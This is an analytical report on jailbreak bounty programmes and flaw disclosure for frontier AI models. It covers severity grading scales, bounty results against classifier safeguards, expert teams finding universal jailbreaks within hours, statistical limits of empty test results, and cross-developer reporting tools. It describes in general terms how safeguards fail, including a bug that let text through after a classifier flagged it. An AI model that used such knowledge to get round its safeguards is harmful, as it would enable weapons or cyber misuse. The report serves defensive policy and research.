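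If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, staff stop the calculation and grade the finding CJS-0, however easy or famous the technique is. A jailbreak that finds the logging flaw Log4Shell could therefore have been serious in December 2021 but would be CJS-0 today, even though the model does the same thing each time.

A CJS grade can therefore change over time. A jailbreak that staff grade Medium in March could be Informational by September if somebody releases an open-weight model with the same ability in between. This is sensible as a measure of added harm, since blocking Fable 5 from doing something that a free model does would protect nobody. It also means that a slow developer's backlog can shrink even if it fixes nothing.

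If a jailbroken rival model counts as an existing tool, a weakness shared by several leading models can be graded too low. Suppose a technique gets the same expert-level exploit out of two companies' models, and nothing else can produce it. Each company can point to the other's model and grade its own case at zero, although an attacker has gained a great deal. Counting only what other models will do without a jailbreak would prevent this, but testers would then have to use the rivals' safeguards as they stood at the time, which complicates the testing.

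The total from the four axes gives a provisional grade, which staff may raise but never lower. Anthropic lists three reasons for raising it but allows others. The jailbreak may have produced something alarming in itself, such as an unknown critical hole in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model, so that no repair is possible soon. Or it may combine with other unrepaired findings into something materially worse. The rule gives some protection against the low grading that Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry about, since staff can't later reduce a High result to Medium, but it doesn't prevent low scores on the axes themselves.

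### Two invented reports

In the first invented report, a researcher sends Anthropic a link to a post with 50,000 views. The post contains a prompt that, on the first attempt, gets Fable 5 to write a script for trying common passwords against a login page. The technique is public, so it gets the full score for discoverability, and it needs no skill, so it scores high on ease of weaponisation. But free tools for guessing passwords have existed for decades, so the capability gain is zero and the report is graded CJS-0.

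That grade could be misleading. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block password attacks, so the post has exposed a real gap in the safeguard, and the person who wrote it may not have tried anything harder. The grade reflects only what has been tested, so staff should run the prompt on harder tasks before closing the report. If it also produces working exploits for unknown flaws, the jailbreak is Critical.

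In the second, a specialist spends four months on a technique that works about once in fifteen attempts, and only against one mail server program. When it works, the model finds a critical, previously unknown hole in that program, which millions of organisations run. She reports it privately. Most experts could not produce this output, so capability gain gets the top score of 4. Breadth gets 0 because the technique works on a single vulnerability. Discoverability also gets 0, because the technique took months to develop and a trusted reporter is keeping it secret. Ease of weaponisation is low. Three of the four axes add little or nothing to the total, so the provisional grade will be far below that of a public, universal jailbreak.

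Most people would find the second report much more alarming than its total suggests. Anthropic allows a higher grade when the output is serious enough, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable, and gives a novel critical hole in widely deployed software as an example. The outcome then depends on the graders' judgement, which a public scale can guide but not replace. The mail server's maker also needs to hear about the hole at once, whatever grade the jailbreak gets.

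Discoverability creates a further problem, because publishing a technique would raise its grade. A researcher who thought that staff had underrated her report could force a higher grade by publishing the technique, which Anthropic hopes she won't do. The discoverability axis is still useful for deciding what to repair first, since a public technique is more urgent than a secret one. If Anthropic ever tied rewards to the scale, it would be wise to leave discoverability out.

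### Criticism and rival scales

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has been software security's common scale for about two decades, rating flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic cites it as a precedent. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (July 2026) welcomes a common scale but draws several warnings from the history of CVSS. Organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although a score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The article cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair requirements for US federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances.

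A separate scoring system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The CJS scale has no axis for exploitation. This omission seems avoidable, because the developer of a hosted model keeps logs and can search them for other accounts that used the technique, whereas the maker of ordinary software often cannot see attacks on its customers. Staff could add what they find to the grade within hours of a report.

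The article's other main criticism is that the same jailbreak has different consequences in different products. A jailbroken customer service chatbot may embarrass the company that runs it, whereas a jailbroken agent that controls live computer systems could shut them down. Anthropic could hardly include this in its own grade, since one model serves thousands of products and Anthropic may not know what each is permitted to do. Its customers would have to adjust the grade themselves. Resilient Cyber notes that CVSS left organisations with a similar task, which most never did.

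Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer the CJS scale to merge with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The OWASP system was at version 0.8 in July and also covers other AI risks, such as tampering with training data. The author is a founding member of the OWASP system and admits to being biased. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are otherwise critical of self-grading, support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other catastrophic risks.

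Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. With a Forum scale, developers would not have to adopt a competitor's, but they would still be grading themselves.

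0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI, publishes the formula for its scores, which run from 0 to 10, in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The share of tested vendors affected contributes up to 2.5 points, so a technique that works on one of five vendors gets 0.5. The share of models affected contributes up to 1.5 points. The other six points depend on how well the technique transfers to other subjects and how dangerous the outputs are.

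A technique scores higher at 0DIN if it works on many companies' models, whereas the CJS scale can give a jailbreak a lower score if other models have the same abilities. 0DIN ranks techniques, and one that defeats every company's safeguards is a bigger discovery. Anthropic estimates how much an attacker gains from a particular jailbreak of its model, given everything else the attacker could use. A developer would probably prefer 0DIN's approach for rewarding research and Anthropic's for deciding quickly whether to restrict a model.

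### The response to a top grade

Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it confirms the severity. It gives the example of a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. In June it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. It has separately promised the US government that it will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the appropriate officials, and share the new safeguards so that officials can have them tested independently.

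The promise to act immediately applies only once a report is confirmed, so it doesn't limit how long confirmation takes. If a report arrives at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and nobody opens it until Monday, an attacker could have a day and a half to exploit the flaw without Anthropic breaking its promise. Round-the-clock monitoring removes most of that delay if the people on duty can test a report themselves or wake somebody who can. They would also need the authority to switch something off before they fully understand the flaw.

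It is less certain how many jailbreaks the promise covers. An attack in progress on a power grid is far more extreme than Anthropic's published example of a CJS-4, a shared prompt that works across many offensive tasks. Such a prompt could exist for weeks before anyone did serious damage with it, and a quick response would do the most good during that time. Anthropic would clarify the commitment by saying it applies to every CJS-4.

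### Reports written by AI

All of these procedures depend on people having time to carry them out. AI tools have made plausible reports easy to produce, but checking one still takes an expert's attention. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new reports in 2026 amid the resulting surge. If a programme receives 100 reports a month, five of them valid, and staff spend an hour on each report, they work 20 hours for every valid one. If AI-written submissions triple the number of invalid reports and add no valid ones, they work 58 hours for every valid report, and the five researchers with real findings wait almost three times as long for an answer.

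Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration, which is a better filter than a ban on AI-written reports would be. Some researchers use AI to describe a real flaw in a language they don't write well, and AI systems also find real flaws themselves. Human authors can waste just as much of the staff's time by reporting flaws that don't exist.

Jailbreak reports are easier to check than most bug reports. To verify a reported flaw in ordinary software, an engineer may have to read the code and build a test. A jailbreak report comes with a prompt, which a program can run twenty times against the question list before anyone opens the report. Invented jailbreaks would fail this test. The program could also group prompts that a single classifier update blocks, which would catch some of the variants that a language model can generate from one original.

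Automation helps less with the reports that survive. A second model could read the answers first, but someone who knows biology or network security still has to judge whether they are correct and would help an attacker, and few people can do that. If AI-written submissions include many real jailbreaks of modest severity, a queue will form at the grading stage, and a developer will need a severity scale just to decide which reports its experts should read first.

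## What have the bounties found?

Participants in Anthropic's bounties and public challenge have found six universal jailbreaks since 2024, all against earlier versions of its classifiers. They also found many more techniques that worked on only some of the test questions. OpenAI has not published results from its biological bounties. Several tests ended without a universal jailbreak, but this is limited evidence of safety, because expert testers with better access have found universal jailbreaks in leading models within hours.

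### Anthropic's first two tests

For its private bounty in 2024, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively took part. They had to find a single technique that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

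None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. Rewards rose with the number of answers, so Anthropic still paid out $95,000 in total. When staff required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. In their illustrative model, an attacker as good as the best participant has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But an attacker who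 already knows eight of the steps needs only two answers, and has a 36% chance of getting both. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers who start with some expertise.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product, and the bounty could not show whether a more permissive version would do as well.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. A programming error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged the text. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report because the classifier had worked. The find was still valuable, since an attacker wouldn't care which component failed.

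In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four techniques universal and another borderline, and paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

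The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target. In normal service, staff could have investigated accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers and fixed any weaknesses they found.

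### The May 2025 bounty and later classifiers

Anthropic (2025) opened another private bounty in May 2025 to test an unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and on 22 May it moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. The announcement gives no results.

Some of them probably appear in a later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of four successive systems. The first two guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The paper does not name the May bounty, but it describes bounties with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants had eight questions, and the answers they obtained again needed half the detail of an unguarded model's. An attack that got answers to more than five questions counted as high-risk, and one that got answers to all eight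 counted as universal.

| Classifier system | Model guarded | Test requests | High-risk attacks | Universal jailbreaks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap check on everything, then a stronger check on suspicious cases | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
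| Production system of January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks against the first system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates, and the one against the second took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the production system, and their only high-risk attack took 30 hours to find.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the production system had been as weak as the first, 198,000 requests would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it had been as weak as the third, that chance would have been about 48%. The tests are therefore moderate evidence that the production system is stronger than the first and hardly any evidence that it is stronger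 than the third. Its practical advantages are much clearer. It uses 3.5% of the computing power the first system needed and refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests.

A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Participants in the third system's bounty sent 569,000 requests without finding one. Experts working outside the bounty then found more than one, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

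### Testing before Fable 5's release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. SC Media summarised the test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. Participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but found two that worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use (useful to defenders as well as attackers). None of the 2,000 submissions to a private bounty contained a successful jailbreak. Another tester, 10a Labs, put Fable's safeguards on a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and spent 20 hours trying and failing to make it create ransomware.

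The US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations also tested the safeguards. Anthropic put the total, including its own staff's work, at thousands of hours in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but that somebody probably would eventually. Anthropic published the statement within days of the release, after a report of a narrow jailbreak had led the government to issue the directive.

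Outsiders disputed how well the safeguards had held. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. 0DIN, a bounty operator with a commercial interest in such claims, wrote that it already had eleven jailbreaks that worked on the model. Even if all eleven worked, they would not contradict Anthropic's statement unless at least one was universal.

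### What does an empty result show?

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, and each find is independent of the others, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT). The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance is 5%, so rT = ln 20, or about 3. If testers find none in 1,000 hours, the upper bound is about 3 finds per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, they would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one.

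A rate of 3 per 1,000 hours means one find every 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work by one person. The Fable 5 bounty therefore did not rule out a universal jailbreak that a team of five could find in under two weeks. It did more or less rule out very easy ones, because testers would almost certainly have found a universal jailbreak within 1,000 hours if it took ten hours to find on average.

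The same method gives upper bounds for the other tests. The public challenge had one find, so its upper bound is the rate at which the chance of one find or none would be 5%.

| Test | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Upper bound per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, 2024 | 4,720 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Production classifiers, January 2026 | 1,736 | 0 | 1.7 |
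| Fable 5 public bounty, June 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |

The February challenge has a lower upper bound than the two later tests, even though someone beat it, because it lasted more hours. One find in 3,700 hours is a rate of 0.27 per 1,000. If testers could beat Fable 5's safeguards at the same rate, a 1,000-hour test would still find nothing about 76% of the time. The comparison is rough because the tasks and testers differed, but it shows that a short test can establish little about rare jailbreaks.

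All these bounds assume a constant rate, which the results of the February challenge contradict. All four successes came in the last two of its seven days. If effort was spread evenly and success was equally likely each day, the chance of that happening was (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Participants had probably learned from their failures. Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have drawn in better people or persuaded participants to keep trying.

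Differences in skill matter even more. If beginners with no chance of success contributed 950 of the 1,000 hours and experts contributed 50, the test rules out only expert rates above 3 finds in 50 hours, or one every 17 hours. The experts' rate matters because a criminal group would presumably use its most skilled member.

How the hours are divided among participants also matters. The jailbreak against Anthropic's second system took 100 hours. A hundred people who each gave up after ten hours would log 1,000 hours without anyone getting close to finding such a jailbreak. The hour counts are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues calculated theirs from usage logs, adjusted them using participants' own reports, and warned that the result might be too high.

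Participants may also have little reason to do their best work. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour in the 2024 bounty and about $15 in the February challenge, where most participants earned nothing. An expert could probably earn more from ordinary security work. Someone who found a universal jailbreak might prefer to sell it or keep it for later. In 2024, those who reported one had no financial reason to improve it, because an answer with half the detail earned the full amount. Anthropic later added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail.

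Finally, a result applies only to the version tested. The developer may strengthen a classifier the following week, which would make the bound too pessimistic. It may also introduce a programming error like the one in 2024 and make a system with a good record easy to attack. Attackers' tools also improve, so the rate of finds can rise even if the safeguards stay the same.

### How long do experts take?

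AISI measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that this time had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on security research policy, dates AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 to 30 April 2026. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

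AISI got similar results with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some jailbreaks leave a model too impaired to be useful, but these did not appear to make it worse at hacking. By the launch in July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

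These times are shorter than an outside attacker would need, because OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies, access to the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate reports of each classifier's decision. An ordinary attacker sees only that a request has failed, and may lose the account after too many attempts. The subject also matters, because a developer cannot block cyber requests as broadly as requests about biological weapons when many defenders make legitimate ones.

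Even so, in AISI's tests a few experts with good access found in hours what hundreds of bounty participants had failed to find in thousands of hours, although the two groups were attacking different systems. A developer that wants to know whether a universal jailbreak exists will probably learn more from a week of such testing than from another 1,000 hours of open competition. A bounty, however, can continue after release and reach people the developer would never have thought to hire.

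OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time. It tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the original safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks. After the safeguards were repaired, it succeeded on none, though a reworked version might still succeed.

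### Why has OpenAI paid so few rewards?

OpenAI has run biological bounties since July 2025, starting with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) for ChatGPT agent. In its announcements for that round and later ones, OpenAI does not report how many people took part, what they submitted or whether anybody won.

When OpenAI doubled the reward in July 2026, it included GPT-5.5, which had less than three weeks of testing left. The original reward was for the first person to succeed, so this may be indirect evidence that nobody had. OpenAI may equally have decided to pay for more than one universal jailbreak.

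OpenAI has published slightly more about its other biological testing. Experts who attacked GPT-5.5 got the model itself to answer requests it should have refused. A separate classifier identified the most serious of these jailbreaks, and the final safeguards blocked all the ones OpenAI had verified.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which mainly covers hijacked agents, has attracted criticism for paying very little. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a spring 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted six rewarded reports in the programme's history. The average reward over the latest three months was $250, which was also the minimum, so every reward in that period must have been $250. The post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so the count may include an earlier private phase.

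The post gives three explanations. OpenAI's systems may already be robust, which the author considers most likely. Too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may define valid reports narrowly to spend less.

The programme's rules give some support to the last explanation, though not to the motive. They exclude general jailbreaks and set a 50% threshold, which would turn away many real flaws even if OpenAI applied the rules generously. Low payments may also have contributed to the small number of reports. A researcher who spent 30 hours on a hijack and received $250 would have earned about $8 an hour, and might not come back. AISI's results do not settle the matter, because jailbreaking a model for one's own use is a different problem from hijacking somebody else's agent.

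OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the number of submissions and its reasons for rejecting them. If it had received only 20 reports, weak publicity or low pay would be the likely problem. If it had received 2,000 and most described attacks that did not work, its systems would look strong. If many described attacks that worked 30% of the time, the threshold would be the problem. The post recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with dangerous details removed, so that researchers can see what is worth submitting. It also recommends that developers study how much their bounties help, which it acknowledges may be very little.

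### Payouts and repair times

Anthropic published total payouts for the 2024 bounty and the February challenge, but only maximum rewards for the bounties that followed. OpenAI has not published the total or the number of rewards for its biological bounties. Neither company has published how long it usually takes to fix a flaw reported through a bounty. The closest available figure comes from the private testing of GPT-5.6. The four firms involved got access on 3 June, and OpenAI had dealt with all their findings before the launch on 9 July, so no fix took more than 36 days.

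How quickly developers fix jailbreaks matters as much as how often attackers find them. If attackers find one new jailbreak a week and each works for four weeks before the developer blocks it, about four will be working at any time. If the developer blocks each one within a day, usually none will be working.

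## How do reports reach every developer affected?

A report usually reaches a second developer only if the researcher sends it herself. AI companies accept reports about their own products, but there is little sign that they share those reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. A neutral coordinator, an industry agreement or a new shared form called FLARE-AI can get a report to more developers, but each misses some.

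### Separate channels for a shared flaw

Developers train their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that affected several AI services. But not every technique transfers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research in which one of them combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in one model therefore cannot be sure which other developers to tell without testing their models, and she may not have access to all of them.

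Researchers can report a flaw to every developer it might affect. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to extract part of a hosted model through its API. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the companies whose products they knew to be affected until defences were in place. They also sent advance copies of the paper to every company that might be affected, even where they could not fully verify the attack.

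Few people who find a flaw will go to that much trouble, and the reporting channels make it harder. Of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, four belong to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and accept reports only about their owner's products. The other eight accept reports about anyone's AI system, but they belong to coordinators, databases and similar bodies, which cannot fix a developer's model.

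The forms also range in length from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI. Only three of the twelve systems allow anonymous reports. Eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but this count includes developers' own bounties, and the team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Only Google and CERT/CC ask on their forms whether the flaw is already public, although the people who receive reports called this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

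Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A user who came across a jailbreak by accident probably would not spend that long reporting it, though someone who had already worked on one for weeks might.

Confidentiality terms can stop a researcher from reporting a jailbreak to a second developer. Anthropic's biological bounty bars participants from disclosing a jailbreak outside the programme without consent, even after it is fixed, and OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that neither clearly lets a participant tell another developer that its model has the same flaw. The bounties that pay most for universal jailbreaks may therefore stop other developers from learning about the most widely applicable ones. Anthropic's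 unpaid cyber programme, by contrast, explicitly allows researchers to report the same jailbreak to other companies.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an open-source website that produces one report for many recipients. Longpre and colleagues designed it with advice from the 49 experts, who came from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The site accepts every kind of AI flaw, so reporters don't have to work out first whether a flaw counts as a security or a safety problem.

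The form begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first two are whether the flaw has caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. Those answers sort the report into one of four types: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A ransomware jailbreak that nobody has used would be a vulnerability. The third question is about child sexual abuse material, and anyone who answers yes gets directions to the proper authorities instead of a form to submit.

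After that, the form shows only the questions relevant to that type. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. She names the models affected, and the software uses her answers to suggest recipients. If she names two companies' models, it selects both developers and adds suitable coordinators and incident databases. She can change the selection, or download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, so an intruder would find no central store of working jailbreaks there.

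The finished report is machine-readable, meaning each piece of information has a standard label that other software can recognise. A developer's system could read the model's name and the reporter's publication plans without staff copying them from an email. The software can also convert a report into the formats that CERT/CC and others already use. The design lets developers receive the full technical details while public databases get only what is safe to publish.

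Such a system could also multiply triage work. If a report takes an hour to check, sending it to twelve developers uses twelve hours of staff time, even if the flaw doesn't exist. Security researchers who tried early versions warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested using software to recognise them. The machine-readable format may also suit large companies better than small ones, which have fewer engineers to connect it to their systems.

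No one has yet measured FLARE-AI's benefits. When it launched in July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demonstration and wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take part. Security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped the team replace confusing terms and add missing options. The team could learn from these tests whether people understood the form, but not whether developers would fix flaws sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research.

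### Coordinators, industry sharing and direct contact

Somebody still has to decide which companies are affected, and CERT/CC has done this for conventional software since 1988. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says a reporter may find a problem in one model without checking whether other companies' products share it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating repairs. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE ID, a shared reference number, and publish a note about it.

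A coordinator has advantages over a researcher acting alone. Its staff already have contacts at many companies, can check a report once for all of them, and don't compete with any of them. But a coordinator cannot repair a model or make its developer do so. CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks includes an acknowledgement from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which promised to keep improving its model's protection, but this doesn't show that it fixed the problem.

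CVE IDs also suit installed software better than hosted models. They help customers check whether they are running a version with the flaw, but users of a hosted model often can't see which version they are using, and the developer may change it without notice. Companies that build products on somebody else's model would benefit most, since a CERT/CC note could warn them even if the model's developer had not.

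Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to privately share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six companies in the pilot. A member can share a jailbreak, and the others may use it for specified safety purposes, such as testing their own models or improving their defences. The Forum also set legal rules to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law.

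The scope is deliberately narrow. The Forum argues that vague rules would give staff too much information they cannot use, and that companies will share less if taking part could bring penalties or trigger a legal duty to report. These are good reasons for limiting what the six firms share, but they don't help companies outside the group, such as SpaceXAI. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try the arrangement with other leading developers, and in May it was still working on this.

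The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and that this has helped make their models safer. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks they shared or how long repairs took after a warning. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member also has no assurance that the company will pass it to the other five.

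Direct contact can work faster than either arrangement when the sender knows whom to call. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers, yet he and Barton-Cooper write that they have needed personal contacts on the right teams to get their findings noticed. Most researchers have no such contacts. Some evaluation groups have made early warning a standing policy. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks like security holes, so the group tells developers about them before it publishes. Such a policy lets developers know what to expect, but it covers only the flaws that one organisation finds.

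### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately. Developers would publish their grading rubrics and accept reports all year on a wide range of harms. They would limit NDAs to dangerous outputs and full prompts, which would let researchers warn governments and other affected developers and, after a fix or an agreed delay, describe their work in general terms. They would also routinely share jailbreak data and defences through the Forum, and publish how much they use it.

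For the longer term, the pair propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check the identity of anyone who submits a jailbreak and, with help from outside specialists, grade the submission against a common standard. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the developers to fix the flaw. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay her from a fund the developers provide, and release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model took to fix.

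Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had already recommended a central body to sort reports and coordinate the organisations involved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add a common grade, a shared source of payment and published repair times. Published repair times would probably do most to change developers' behaviour. If customers could see that one company took four days to block a jailbreak and another took ninety, the slower one would have a commercial reason to improve.

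The clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for theft, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many models, including jailbreaks that no developer had yet fixed. It could reduce this risk by deleting the technical details sooner, or by storing them separately from the reporter's identity and the list of affected models, but its experts would still need to see them. And it would not be very independent if the developers paid for it and could withdraw whenever they disliked a grade.

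Developers do not appear to have replied publicly to the proposals. Google's existing position conflicts with part of them, as it has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers the reporting tools in its products. Anthropic's cyber programme, unlike its biological one, already meets some of the demands, since it has no NDA and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing. Anthropic's draft severity scale could supply the common grade, but only for cyber jailbreaks.

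Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from acknowledging reports, because a written record could later help show that the company knew of a danger. If so, a clearinghouse would face resistance even from companies that want better information, because it would create such a record.

### How quickly do developers respond?

The published evidence on response times consists of a few cases, most of which are not about misuse. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues told four suppliers of large language systems about a flaw that let attackers mislead language-processing systems with manipulated text. They also told nineteen suppliers of programming tools about a related flaw that let attackers use similar tricks to hide changes in source code.

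Most of the programming-tool teams acted, though some needed prodding. According to the researchers' Light Blue Touchpaper blog post, *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, only Google among the four language suppliers had done anything by the time the researchers presented the results the following year. Microsoft later began work on a fix. To explain the difference, the researchers suggest that data scientists may have a different attitude to security from programmers, that large models take longer to rebuild and test, and that the press paid less attention to attacks on AI.

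The comparison is informative because the same team reported both flaws, but four suppliers are too few to represent an industry. The result is also old, and developers can now often block a technique by updating a classifier instead of retraining the main model, so the second explanation has probably become weaker.

The same disclosure showed that reaching many companies takes a lot of work. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) reports that different suppliers wanted the team to use different channels, including web forms, bounty platforms, ordinary email and an encrypted mailing list. It also warns that commercial bounties and coordination platforms may create conflicting incentives. For example, a researcher might lose a reward by telling a coordinator about a flaw that a company wanted to keep confidential.

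In a more recent case, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft found that somebody watching a user's encrypted traffic could often guess the topic of her chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data. The method was very accurate for 17 of the 28 models they tested (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*). They told the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never answered, and the researchers published in November.

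The four companies therefore took about two to four months to release fixes. Microsoft was the slowest, although its own staff had discovered the flaw, so early knowledge does not guarantee a quick repair. The fixes were also partial. All three defences that McDonald and Bar Or tested weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

In another case, researchers told OpenAI on 17 January 2025 about a way to weaken a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, the further training that customers can give a hosted model. They filed a formal security report six days later. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) records that OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid a bounty on 21 February, 35 days after the first contact. The researchers also told Anthropic, which confirmed that it understood the flaw, and both companies agreed to publication. The paper gives no date for a repair, so the 35 days measure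 only how long OpenAI took to accept the report and pay for it.

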